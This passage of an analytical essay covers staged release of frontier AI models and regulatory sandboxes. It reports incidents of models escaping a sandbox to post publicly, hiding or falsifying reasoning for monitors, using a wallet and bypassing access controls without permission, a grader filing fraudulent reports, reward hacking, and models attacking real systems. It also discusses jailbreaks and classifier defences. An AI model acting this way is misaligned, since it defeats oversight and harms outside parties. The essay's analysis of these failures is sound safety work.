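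The theory may be too pessimistic, though, in treating the catastrophe as a single event. Many harms from AI products would reach different people at different doses. In the German petrol markets, some towns could cross their local threshold before most others did. If a company or regulator measures outcomes in each place and the harm appears promptly, the first places to cross can provide a warning for the rest, although the damage in those first places may still be permanent.

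## Staged release of frontier AI models

Developers of the most capable AI systems, known as *frontier models*, rely on early warnings of this kind. They release a model, see what goes wrong while the damage is limited, and use what they learn to make the next one safer. The dose in such a release combines how capable the model is with how much access people have to it, and some harms appear only when both are high.

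Suppose one user in a million would try to use a model for a serious cyberattack. With a weaker model, such an attempt succeeds 0.1 percent of the time, and with a stronger one 10 percent of the time. The expected numbers of successful attacks are:

| | 1,000 users | 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaker model** | 0.000001 | 0.1 |
| **Stronger model** | 0.0001 | 10 |

A company that gave the weaker model to everyone and the stronger one to a thousand people would probably see no successful attack in either release. Giving the stronger model to everyone would then lead to about ten. The company could have predicted this by counting attempts as well as successes. The wide release of the weaker model would involve about 100 attempts, and laboratory tests could show that one in ten would succeed with the stronger model. (The prediction would be too low if a stronger model attracted more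 attackers.)

### From GPT-2 to a "continuous world"

The practice goes back to GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared malicious uses and at first withheld the full version. It published the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, in four steps: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. In May it also shared sample texts from all four sizes, so six months before the largest model's weights became public, researchers could study its writing and train software to detect it.

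OpenAI could not recall weights once it had published them, but it could still have withheld the larger versions. The gaps of about three months between releases gave delayed harms some time to appear. No serious harm followed, which is evidence about models of up to 1.5 billion parameters in 2019 but not about larger ones.

By 2025 OpenAI had come to see that caution as part of an outdated view. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any task a person can, to arrive in a single leap. In such a "discontinuous world", developers can only practise for the leap by treating present systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In this "continuous world", developers learn from each system how to make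 the next one safe, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI calls this policy *iterative deployment*.

Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, objected that the caution had been justified and that the release was fully consistent with iterative deployment. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued similarly in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that nobody knew in advance what GPT-2 would do. A staged release tests the guess that a model is harmless while the developer can still stop, so the test was not a mistake just because the guess proved right.

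The argument from continuity also has a gap, because usefulness can grow smoothly from one model to the next while harm jumps, as divergence does on curve B.

OpenAI may limit a risky model to trusted users, or release technologies the model develops instead of the model itself. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, said the company would significantly change its deployment plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. Such a shift is hard to recognize before the release that causes it.

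### What iterative deployment assumes

One release can make the next safer only if dangers first appear in a form people can survive, the developer notices them, and the next model is similar enough for the lessons to apply.

Many dangers probably have a mild early form. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days and promised tests for the problem. But some dangers may give no warning. Testers can learn from a model that tries to deceive them and fails, but not from a more capable one that succeeds. Mowshowitz expects safety methods to stop working at about the time their failure becomes more dangerous, because greater capability causes both.

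Mowshowitz also thinks sudden changes have already happened, and lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research tool Deep Research as plausible cases. The list is based on what felt new in each model, not on measurements of harm before and after the supposed jump. It is better evidence that the uses of AI can change quickly than that proxy divergence can.

Problems may become harder to notice as models improve. Developers partly rely on reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites people familiar with the companies' internal debates who said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for human monitors. If the true rate of misbehaviour rose from 1 to 2 to 4 percent over three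 models while the share that monitors caught fell from 80 to 40 to 20 percent, the developer would observe 0.8 percent each time and conclude that nothing had changed.

How much capability each release adds depends partly on how fast research moves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that AI research inside Anthropic now runs about 1.9 times as fast as it otherwise would, and possibly up to 3 times. If capability kept pace, two months between releases would bring nearly as much progress as four months used to. To keep the gains per release the same size, a developer would have to release more often or slow its research. More frequent releases would leave less time for delayed harms to appear before the next one.

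Despite these objections, Mowshowitz supported iterative deployment for the models of early 2025, provided that developers took proper precautions and also used it to find out when to stop. Economists' stopping rule for unknown thresholds has the same aim, but it requires probabilities that a series of harmless releases does not provide on its own.

### When holding a model back helps

A staged release does little good when a new model is only slightly better than those anyone can already use, because attackers can use an older model with nearly the same results. Staging matters much more when a model is close to enabling a serious attack that earlier models could not enable, because even a small advance may then make the attack possible. It also matters more when a developer's pre-release tests are weak, since the first users may reveal what the tests missed.

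*Beware delaying public deployment*, written when Anthropic had held back its Claude Mythos model for about four months, argues that such delays widen the gap between the models companies use internally and those the public can use, which gives the public and the government less chance to understand the technology and prepare for it, and leaves a few companies with more of the power that comes with it.

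Delay can also make the steps in capability larger, depending on what happens afterwards. Suppose a company finishes a model every two months, each one unit more capable than the last. If it releases every model six months late, the public still gets steps of one unit, although the company's own model is three units ahead. If it holds back three models and releases the fourth, the public gets a step of four units. A steady delay could also lead to a large step if somebody stole the newest model and published its weights.

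One advantage of a steady delay, according to the post, is that if trusted defenders get the strongest models first, they can repair weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. But a company would need discipline to keep delaying while rivals released their newest models, and it would give up a lot of revenue. The post considers delay probably good against misuse in the short run and probably bad in the long run.

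The post's main argument is about an earlier stage of development, when a company may use a misaligned model to do AI research and that model could then shape the goals of its successors. By the time a dangerous successor is ready for release, it may be capable enough to pass the company's checks or to escape. The post therefore tentatively recommends delaying public release only when the company also slows development and internal use.

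According to the post, the biggest downside of early release is plausibly that it speeds up AI research. Competitors can use a released model in their own research, or train their models on its answers, a practice called *distillation*. Early release makes each public step smaller, but it may also make the steps come faster. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the post offers only a guess.

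### One model with two levels of access

Anthropic has staged the release of its most capable models by varying both access and safeguards. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organizations that defend computer systems or provide critical software. In June it released two versions of a successor model, as described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had weaker restrictions on cybersecurity and initially went to the same kind of partners as Mythos Preview.

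Fable's main safeguard is a set of *classifiers*, separate AI systems that look for potential misuse. When one flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user was told. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. The public therefore got Fable's full capability in most subjects and less capability in the most dangerous ones.

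This arrangement limits misuse but also hides part of the curve. Millions of ordinary cybersecurity requests to Fable could not show what would happen if everyone had the full model for such work, because the classifiers diverted them. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers had trouble telling which model was answering them. On one programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100 percent.

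Evidence about the full model has to come from Mythos users and from laboratory tests. The users' work can show how much the model helps skilled people find and repair weaknesses. But these users are a poor sample for estimating how many people would use the model for attacks, since Anthropic chose them partly because they seemed trustworthy.

The general release did test the safeguards. Beforehand, Anthropic had paid outsiders to look for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets around the restrictions on almost any request. They found none in over 1,000 hours, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a success is compatible with a success rate as high as one every 333 hours, and attackers worldwide can spend far more time than the testers did.

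The US government then imposed export controls because of a jailbreak technique, and Anthropic suspended access to both models. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the models returned by 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. If 1 percent of attempts got through independently, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The safeguard therefore also relies on Anthropic noticing repeated attempts, which is partly why it keeps records of all traffic to these models for 30 days.

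Anthropic has since widened access to the less restricted version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that by November, organizations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for it through two verification programmes. If Anthropic tracked attempted misuse as it admitted each new group, it could learn how risk changes with access while the model stayed the same. That would be much more informative than changing access and the model at once.

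Fable 5 also had a staged commercial rollout. Subscribers could use it at no extra cost until 22 June, after which they would need to buy additional credits until Anthropic had enough computing capacity. Such a schedule limits the load on the company's computers but does not create comparable groups, because subscribers choose whether to pay extra.

The split also would not reveal every kind of danger. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, and the classifiers were designed mainly to catch dangerous requests from people rather than unauthorized actions by a model during an ordinary task. Anthropic's tests found little such misalignment in Mythos 5, about the same as in Opus 4.8, and the company expected a similar level in Fable.

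Anthropic also evaluates capabilities before each release. Mowshowitz quotes results from a trial in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on biology tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for work done with the less capable Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But none of the reports so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the company's next threshold for biological risk.

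Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants Anthropic to specify what score would have changed it. The scores are graded, so they can show progress before any team produces a feasible plan, but unless Anthropic sets a limit in advance, nobody can tell how close the scores are to it. Mowshowitz also doubts that these tests would reveal a step change before it happened, because someone may suddenly find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses.

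### What OpenAI learned from long-running agents

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how limited use of an internal model, built to work on its own for very long periods, revealed a problem that tests had missed. During one evaluation, the model was supposed to post its results only on OpenAI's internal messaging system, but another set of instructions, which came with the task, called for a public post. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent about an hour finding a way out of its *sandbox*, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and posted publicly.

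This suggests how a small change in behaviour could sharply increase harm. Suppose finding a way out takes an hour on average, with the same chance of success in every minute of trying. A model that tries for one minute gets out 1.7 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for ten minutes, 63 percent for an hour and almost 100 percent for ten hours. The chance of escape rises smoothly with time spent trying, but if each new model persisted ten times as long as the last, a developer could see hardly any escapes from one model and escapes in most runs two models later.

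A developer could learn more about this curve by giving the same model different time limits and estimating how the escape rate rises with running time before permitting runs that last for days. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. This is evidence about how divergence depends on running time, although OpenAI did not publish the rates for runs of different lengths.

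OpenAI paused internal access and turned the observed failures into new tests. It also built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because actions that each look acceptable can together lead to something the user would not approve. When OpenAI replayed earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than the old ones, and it judged the missed actions to be minor. It then restored limited access. The replays mainly tested failures the company already knew about, so they are weaker evidence about new failures.

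The public post also had effects that OpenAI could not undo. The company quickly closed it, but other contestants had already seen the model's method, and six later record entries cited it. No harm followed, because the method only sped up the training of a small language model, but a dangerous discovery could spread in the same way. A model used only inside a company can therefore have a lasting effect outside it.

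OpenAI credits limited, monitored use with revealing these problems, but the monitoring missed other cases for months. In September 2026 the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the total had reached 19 by mid-October. The four newest reports covered incidents from June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of these until August or September. In one of the four, a model used a cryptocurrency wallet without permission. By the time OpenAI disclosed the incident, a successor to that model was already its flagship.

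In another of the June cases, an internal model bypassed access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Its chain of thought had included the question of whether this was ethical. An automated grader meant to assess performance on the research task did not consistently flag the behaviour and marked some of the responses correct. The grader's score was the proxy for the target, which was research done by permitted means.

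Such a gap can grow if training rewards cheating that the grader misses. Forlini cites the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thinks this may explain why OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July. If a model cheats in 0.1 percent of attempts and each round of training doubles the odds of cheating, the rate reaches about 3 percent after five rounds and 51 percent after ten. A developer who notices five rounds late will have missed most of the period when cheating was rare.

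OpenAI says it has since improved its grading, blocked live internet access during training and evaluation, and extended monitoring to all traffic from both. But automated oversight can also fail. In a case from 6 October, one of OpenAI's grader models tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings.

The 19 cases are useful for designing tests, but they do not show how the rate of misbehaviour changes with capability. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish how many runs each model made and what share of those runs OpenAI monitored. Better monitoring can increase the number of reported cases even when the models are misbehaving less.

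### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to sources Mills interviewed in November 2026. Many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. People inside and outside the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training new ones. Mills's account rests on more than two dozen unnamed sources, so it is good evidence of a serious dispute but does not show how common each view is.

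Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Internal use reduces the number of people with access, but not necessarily the amount of work the model does. If 2,000 employees each run 50 agents, the company is running 100,000 agents. These agents may also have access to valuable code and to the training of later models, which a member of the public would not have.

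Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats internal use as the larger danger for some kinds of misalignment and considers catastrophic harm from outside use unlikely by comparison. It also argues, partly from experience with earlier Anthropic models, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the models it covers. But it lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Experience with earlier models is therefore useful evidence only to the extent that no such change has occurred.

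Employees can detect some problems more easily than the public. They may be able to inspect a model's records, recognize strange behaviour and stop a run. But few outsiders can check their conclusions, and the company that gains from a fast model also decides whether it is safe. Some employees told Mills they fear executives will put profits first. OpenAI replied that it has new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

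Internal use also provides almost no evidence about effects that require wide adoption. An AI company cannot learn from its own engineers' use of a model whether publishers will change what they write or whether lonely people will come to depend on the model. Keeping a model internal for a year postpones those effects but teaches the company little about the level of adoption at which they would begin.

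A model can influence the outside world even if a company only uses it internally. Mills describes how companies might keep their strongest models but sell products based on them for business, science and mathematics. Outsiders can check a mathematical proof without having the model, but they would find it much harder to check a large program or a business strategy. Releasing only a model's output is therefore safest where good checks exist.

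### Models that learn after release

All these forms of staged release assume that a model does not change between versions. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as training a model, freezing its weights, evaluating it and releasing it. In *continual learning*, the weights would keep changing in response to users. As of January 2026, according to the paper, continual learning had not arrived at scale for frontier models and was probably some way off.

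Continual learning changes a model's weights after release, so the model that users have today may no longer be the one that passed the tests. A memory feature that looks up a user's earlier conversations doesn't change the weights. A frozen model can still behave differently over time, as OpenAI found when its models forgot instructions during long runs, but the developer can rerun the same weights under the same conditions to study the problem.

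A proxy could diverge further from its goal through ordinary use, even if nobody decides to optimize for it more strongly. Suppose a model is trained on user satisfaction, which is the proxy. When the model refuses a dangerous request, the user replies that the work is legitimate. Most people who say this may be telling the truth, so training on their satisfaction would gradually teach the model to refuse less often.

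Learning would also increase with access. At the 1 percent stage of a rollout, the model would receive about a hundredth as many conversations as after a full launch, so a week at that stage would involve only as much learning as the first 1.7 hours of a full launch. Testers would have to count conversations as well as days before deciding that a stage had lasted long enough.

Oxford AIGI suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, and automatically re-evaluating it if it drifts further. The choice of reference version matters. Suppose a model starts by refusing 99 percent of dangerous requests and loses 1.5 percentage points a month. If evaluators compare it with the previous month's version and allow a loss of up to 2 points, it will pass every check and refuse only 81 percent after a year. If they compare it with the original version, they will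 detect the decline in the second month.

A model that learns from every interaction may also learn from more frequent tests. It could become more cautious whenever a request resembles an evaluation, without becoming safer in ordinary use. Testers could avoid this by evaluating saved copies and discarding them afterwards. Developers could also use saved copies to restore an earlier version, but users would lose anything useful the model had learned since.

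## Regulatory sandboxes as sources of evidence

In most of the tests described above, the company that wants to launch a product also designs the trial, chooses what to measure and decides what to publish. A regulatory sandbox gives a regulator a say in these choices. That could help expose proxy divergence, because a regulator has less reason than the company to prefer the proxy to the target. But sandboxes have so far produced much more evidence about how laws apply to new products than about whether those products harm people.

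(This is a different kind of sandbox from the one that OpenAI's long-running model escaped from.)

### From application to exit report

Suppose a lender wants to use an AI system to decide which customers get loans, but is unsure how the law applies. The lender applies to a sandbox. If the regulator accepts, the two agree on the purpose, length and method of the trial. The regulator then either explains how to comply with the rules or suspends a requirement until the trial ends. The lender uses the system on a limited number of customers while the regulator supervises. At the end, an exit report records what the lender and regulator did and learned.

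A sandbox produces different evidence when the regulator relaxes a rule than when it only clarifies one. If the regulator suspends a rule that a person must review every refusal, the trial can show what happens to applicants without that review. If it only explains the rule, the trial shows whether the lender can comply.

*AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, traces regulatory sandboxes to British financial regulation in 2016. They have since spread to transport, energy, telecommunications and health. A sandbox can consist mainly of conversation. Leaders League's *Bird & Bird, OXYGY and the European Commission publish final Best Practice* sums up the work of the European Blockchain Sandbox as 20 dialogues a year between innovators, regulators and legislators, from 2023 to 2026. Such dialogues may improve the law, but they don't measure proxy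 divergence.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires every member state to set up an AI regulatory sandbox or take part in one. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to move the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. In August 2025, according to a count Marcelin cites, only Spain had a sandbox operating, and five other countries were setting one up. Spain's began with 12 *high-risk* systems, the Act's term for AI in sensitive areas such as employment, education and access to essential services.

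The EU also postponed the Act's main obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. A country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day will have only four months to learn from it before those obligations apply.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter VI* gives the amended text of Article 57, which governs the sandboxes. Trials take place for a limited time before a system goes on the market. If a trial reveals a significant risk that nobody can effectively reduce, the authority can suspend it, temporarily or permanently. The company remains liable for damage to other people. But authorities cannot fine it for breaching the Act if it keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith.

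The authority writes the exit report, and the bodies that later check whether the system complies with the Act must count the report in the system's favour. The public sees the report only if both the company and the authority agree. The authority must also write an annual report on its sandbox, including any incidents, and publish at least a summary of it.

Companies can also test high-risk systems on the public without joining a sandbox. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* sets out the conditions:

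- The company submits a testing plan to the national authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules this out.
- The test lasts at most six months, plus another six if the company explains why it needs them.
- Participants normally have to give informed consent, and they can withdraw at any time.
- The company reports serious incidents, and suspends or ends the test if it cannot reduce the danger immediately.
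- It must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

The last condition is a sensible precaution against hysteresis, but it covers only the system's output, not all of its consequences. A lender can overturn a refusal after three months, but the applicant may have lost the house by then. Regulators will also learn least from these tests about the systems whose effects are hardest to undo, because the condition bars companies from testing such systems this way.

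The amendments also allow the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the Act, to run its own sandbox. This could cover AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as systems within very large online platforms, according to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union. Chatbots that flatter their users and rankings that reward hostile posts would both fall within that scope. But the AI Office does not have to open a sandbox. If it does, small and medium-sized companies will get priority, although effects that need wide adoption are more likely to come from the largest companies.

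### Live testing in Britain and waivers in the United States

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, runs AI Live Testing for firms that are ready to use AI in real markets. The first group started in October 2025. Professional Paraplanner's *FCA announces second cohort for AI live testing* (2026) names seven firms in that group, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. Digital Watch's *UK regulator selects firms for second cohort of AI testing programme* (2026) lists eight more in the second, including Barclays, Experian and UBS. The second group's projects include support for investors, detection of money laundering and payments by AI agents.

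According to the FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, the FCA may give a firm individual guidance, or waive or modify a requirement. AI Live Testing also covers the design of suitable tests, including how to account for consumer outcomes, which are closer to the target than a firm's sales are.

Results are not available yet. The second group began testing in April 2026 and will finish by the end of the year, and the FCA (2026) plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. In October it published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of examples of good and poor practice that draws partly on live testing. Such examples can alert other firms to a mistake, but they do not show how often firms make it.

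American schemes focus more on relaxing rules. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 created a state office that can agree to ease state rules for a company while it tests an AI product. The proposed SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let companies apply for renewable two-year waivers from federal rules. Waivers could provide good evidence of what a rule achieves, but only if someone also tracks similar people to whom the rule still applies.

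### Comparison groups and doses

Article 57 requires a sandbox plan to describe a methodology but does not require a comparison group. Without one, a lender whose customers fall behind on more loans during the trial cannot tell whether the AI system or the economy is responsible.

Comparing the system with the people who used to do the work may not solve the problem. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025), which covers 67 responses from banks, technology companies and others, reports that some firms already make this comparison. In a hypothetical example, staff and the AI system both make mistakes in 2 percent of simple cases and 10 percent of hard ones. If nine-tenths of the system's cases are simple, its error rate is 2.8 percent. If only half of the staff's cases are simple, theirs is 6 percent. The system looks more than twice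 as good, although the two are equally accurate on each kind of case. Randomly assigning cases to the system or to staff would remove the difference.

The Act also does not require testing at more than one dose. A company will usually try one version of its product on a small share of its customers, which gives only one measurement near the low end of the curve. Because an Article 57 sandbox ends before the system goes on the market, it misses the period when the share of people affected grows. Some of the FCA's respondents wanted tests to cover a model's effect on financial markets as well as its own performance, but a trial with eight firms could hardly show what happens when most lenders use similar models.

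Consent also limits the share of a population that can receive the change in tests under Article 60. If 30 percent of a town's residents agree to take part, nobody can test what happens at 40 percent. In the earlier example, where people suffer harm once 8 of their 20 contacts have the change, a test at 30 percent would harm about 23 percent of the town, while full adoption would harm everyone. About 70 percent of those harmed in the test would be people who had not agreed to take part, because the harm depends on what their contacts use. The Act defines the subjects of a test as the people who participate in it, so the consent rule probably does not protect the others.

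### Too few systems and too little time

A trial at a large bank may include many customers, but they all use the same system. To learn how often AI systems go wrong, a regulator has to count systems. If all 15 British firms that the two reports name finished without a serious failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate would be 18 percent. For Spain's 12 systems it would be 22 percent. (The rule of three gives slightly higher limits because it is only approximate for numbers this small.)

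Even these limits apply only to systems like the ones tested. Companies choose whether to enter a sandbox, and those that expect trouble may not. Marcelin warns that companies may also look for the least demanding sandbox in the EU, since some national authorities will have more resources than others. The riskiest systems could then end up in the sandboxes where authorities measure least.

A sandbox trial can answer many ordinary questions about quality. For example, about 440 decisions per group are enough to distinguish an accuracy of 90 percent from one of 95 percent, and some of the FCA's respondents were unsure how to choose between the two. Detecting rare harms to individuals takes hundreds of thousands of people in each group, as it does in an ordinary A/B test. A few respondents pointed out that unlikely events with severe effects are hard to test for.

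Delayed harms are a further problem. Suppose that a system triggers a harm on the first day of an Article 60 test, and that the delay before the harm appears follows the exponential pattern used earlier for pending catastrophes. The chance that it appears before the test ends is:

| Mean delay | Six-month test | Twelve-month test |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 86% | 98% |
| One year | 39% | 63% |
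| Five years | 10% | 18% |

The German researchers hypothesise that pricing software needed about a year to learn to keep petrol prices high. If they are right, a six-month test would have ended too early to detect this.

### Exit reports and missing failures

The public can read an exit report only if both sides agree, so the published reports may give too favourable a picture. Suppose 12 companies finish their trials and 4 of the systems turn out to be harmful. If 7 of the 8 companies with good results agree to publish, but only 1 of the 4 with bad results does, readers will find one harmful system in eight, when the true share is one in three. The annual reports could correct this if they gave the number of trials and described every incident, but an authority may publish only a summary.

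An exit report can also become a proxy. A company that wants quick approval has a reason to choose a method, customers and a trial length that will produce a favorable report. The authority might resist, but Article 57 gives it aims besides learning from evidence, including innovation and faster market access. An authority that wants its sandbox to look successful may not insist on the measurement most likely to reveal a problem.

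The draft EU rules for running the sandboxes limit how much depends on these reports. An exit report would not have the same legal effect as a declaration that a system complies with the Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft implementing regulation*.

### What sandboxes are good for

Marcelin cites studies suggesting that sandboxes have reduced legal uncertainty and increased venture investment in financial technology. The OECD found that sandboxes may help authorities talk to new companies. The World Bank also found benefits in finance, but warned that extra paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh them.

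None of these findings measures harm to customers. Investment may rise because sandboxes improve products, because acceptance reassures investors, or because regulators pick promising firms. The FCA reports that applications to its long-running sandbox and a related service rose by 49 percent in a year. This suggests that firms value the help, but they might like a lax sandbox just as much.

Defenders of sandboxes can fairly reply that measuring harm was never the main purpose. The European Commission argues, in a text reproduced on the website Europalov, that sandboxes help innovators learn how rules apply in practice and help authorities learn which rules may need review. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, likewise describes a process for examining new and complex legal questions in *AI regulatory sandboxes*. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) interprets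 the Commission's latest proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

This kind of learning doesn't need a large sample. If one competent company cannot work out what a rule requires, the rule is probably unclear, and a control group would not make that more certain. Repeatedly revising rules has a drawback, however. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the AI Act as a space for perpetual experimentation and argues that this makes it less stable.

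Early contact with a regulator may also help uncover divergence. For example, an outsider who asked OpenAI how it knew GPT-4o served its users well might have exposed the gap in its tests. The FCA hopes live testing will let firms find risks early and adjust their controls. Companies may also be more open about failures when they don't expect a fine. Some of the FCA's respondents wanted it to keep live testing separate from its ordinary supervision.

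A sandbox can therefore be a good place to find out what to measure, even when it is a poor place to measure it.

### Designing a sandbox as a trial

On 4 December 2026 the EU's member states agreed on a recommendation setting out common principles for sandboxes. It calls for procedures to stop experiments that fail or could cause harm, and includes guidance on collecting and analysing results, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). It also encourages joint guidance on how to evaluate the sandboxes themselves. But the recommendation is not binding, and its call for governments to keep the administrative burden low may discourage careful measurement.

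European law already leaves room for better trials. The Commission has to specify what a real-world testing plan must contain, and it could require a comparison group, several doses and an outcome measured by someone other than the company. The lender could randomly assign consenting applicants to the AI system or to its staff, and an independent researcher could interview both groups about their finances a year later. Article 60 limits the length of the test itself but does not appear to rule out such a follow-up if participants consent.

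The regulator could also combine the results of several firms, which no firm could easily do alone. Suppose 15 firms each assign 20,000 customers to a treatment group and 20,000 to a control group, and all record the same harm in the same way. Together they have 300,000 people per group, enough to detect fairly small changes in a harm that normally affects 0.1 percent of customers.

One bad system could still go unnoticed in the combined figure. If a single firm's system doubles the harm and the other 14 have no effect, the regulator should expect about 320 cases in the treatment groups and 300 in the control groups. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 25. Within the one firm, the numbers would be about 40 and 20. That is a strong hint, but not proof once the regulator allows for having checked 15 firms. The regulator would have good reason to extend that firm's trial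 or investigate the cases individually.

Authorities could look for a threshold in adoption with a randomized saturation design that treats towns as separate markets. The Act allows countries to run sandboxes jointly, which would provide more towns. The need for consent would still limit the highest level of adoption authorities could test.

### When a test reaches the outside world

All these designs assume that a test affects only the people and systems it is meant to affect. In 2026 that assumption failed in several tests of AI models' cybersecurity skills. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models' instructions described their surroundings as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded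 a malicious package to a public software repository.

Anthropic concluded that the models had behaved recklessly, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

Tests like these normally have two protections, a technical boundary and the model's reluctance to do damage. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests a year and each has a 1 in 500 chance of a faulty boundary. The chance of at least one fault that year is 86 percent. If the model's restraint also failed in 1 in 500 tests, independently of the boundary, the yearly chance of both failing in the same test would be only 0.4 percent. But describing the test as a simulation gives the model less reason to hold back, which weakens the second protection in every test, including the few with a faulty boundary.

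The safeguards in European law would only partly help with such a failure. Article 60 requires a procedure for promptly recalling a system when its test ends early, but this would not remove a package that other people may have downloaded. People also cannot consent to a test that nobody expects to reach them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of how the EU will enforce its AI rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, also cited that summer's cases of AI agents escaping their environment when she argued for international AI safety rules.

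The failures showed how the models acted when the systems they attacked were real, which a closed test could not have shown. But outsiders bore the risk, and a failure rate can't be calculated from four cases without the total number of tests.

Testers can check the boundary before relying on it by running a harmless program in the same environment. If that program can reach the internet, so can the model. If it cannot, the boundary may still fail against a model that spends an hour looking for a way out, as OpenAI's did.
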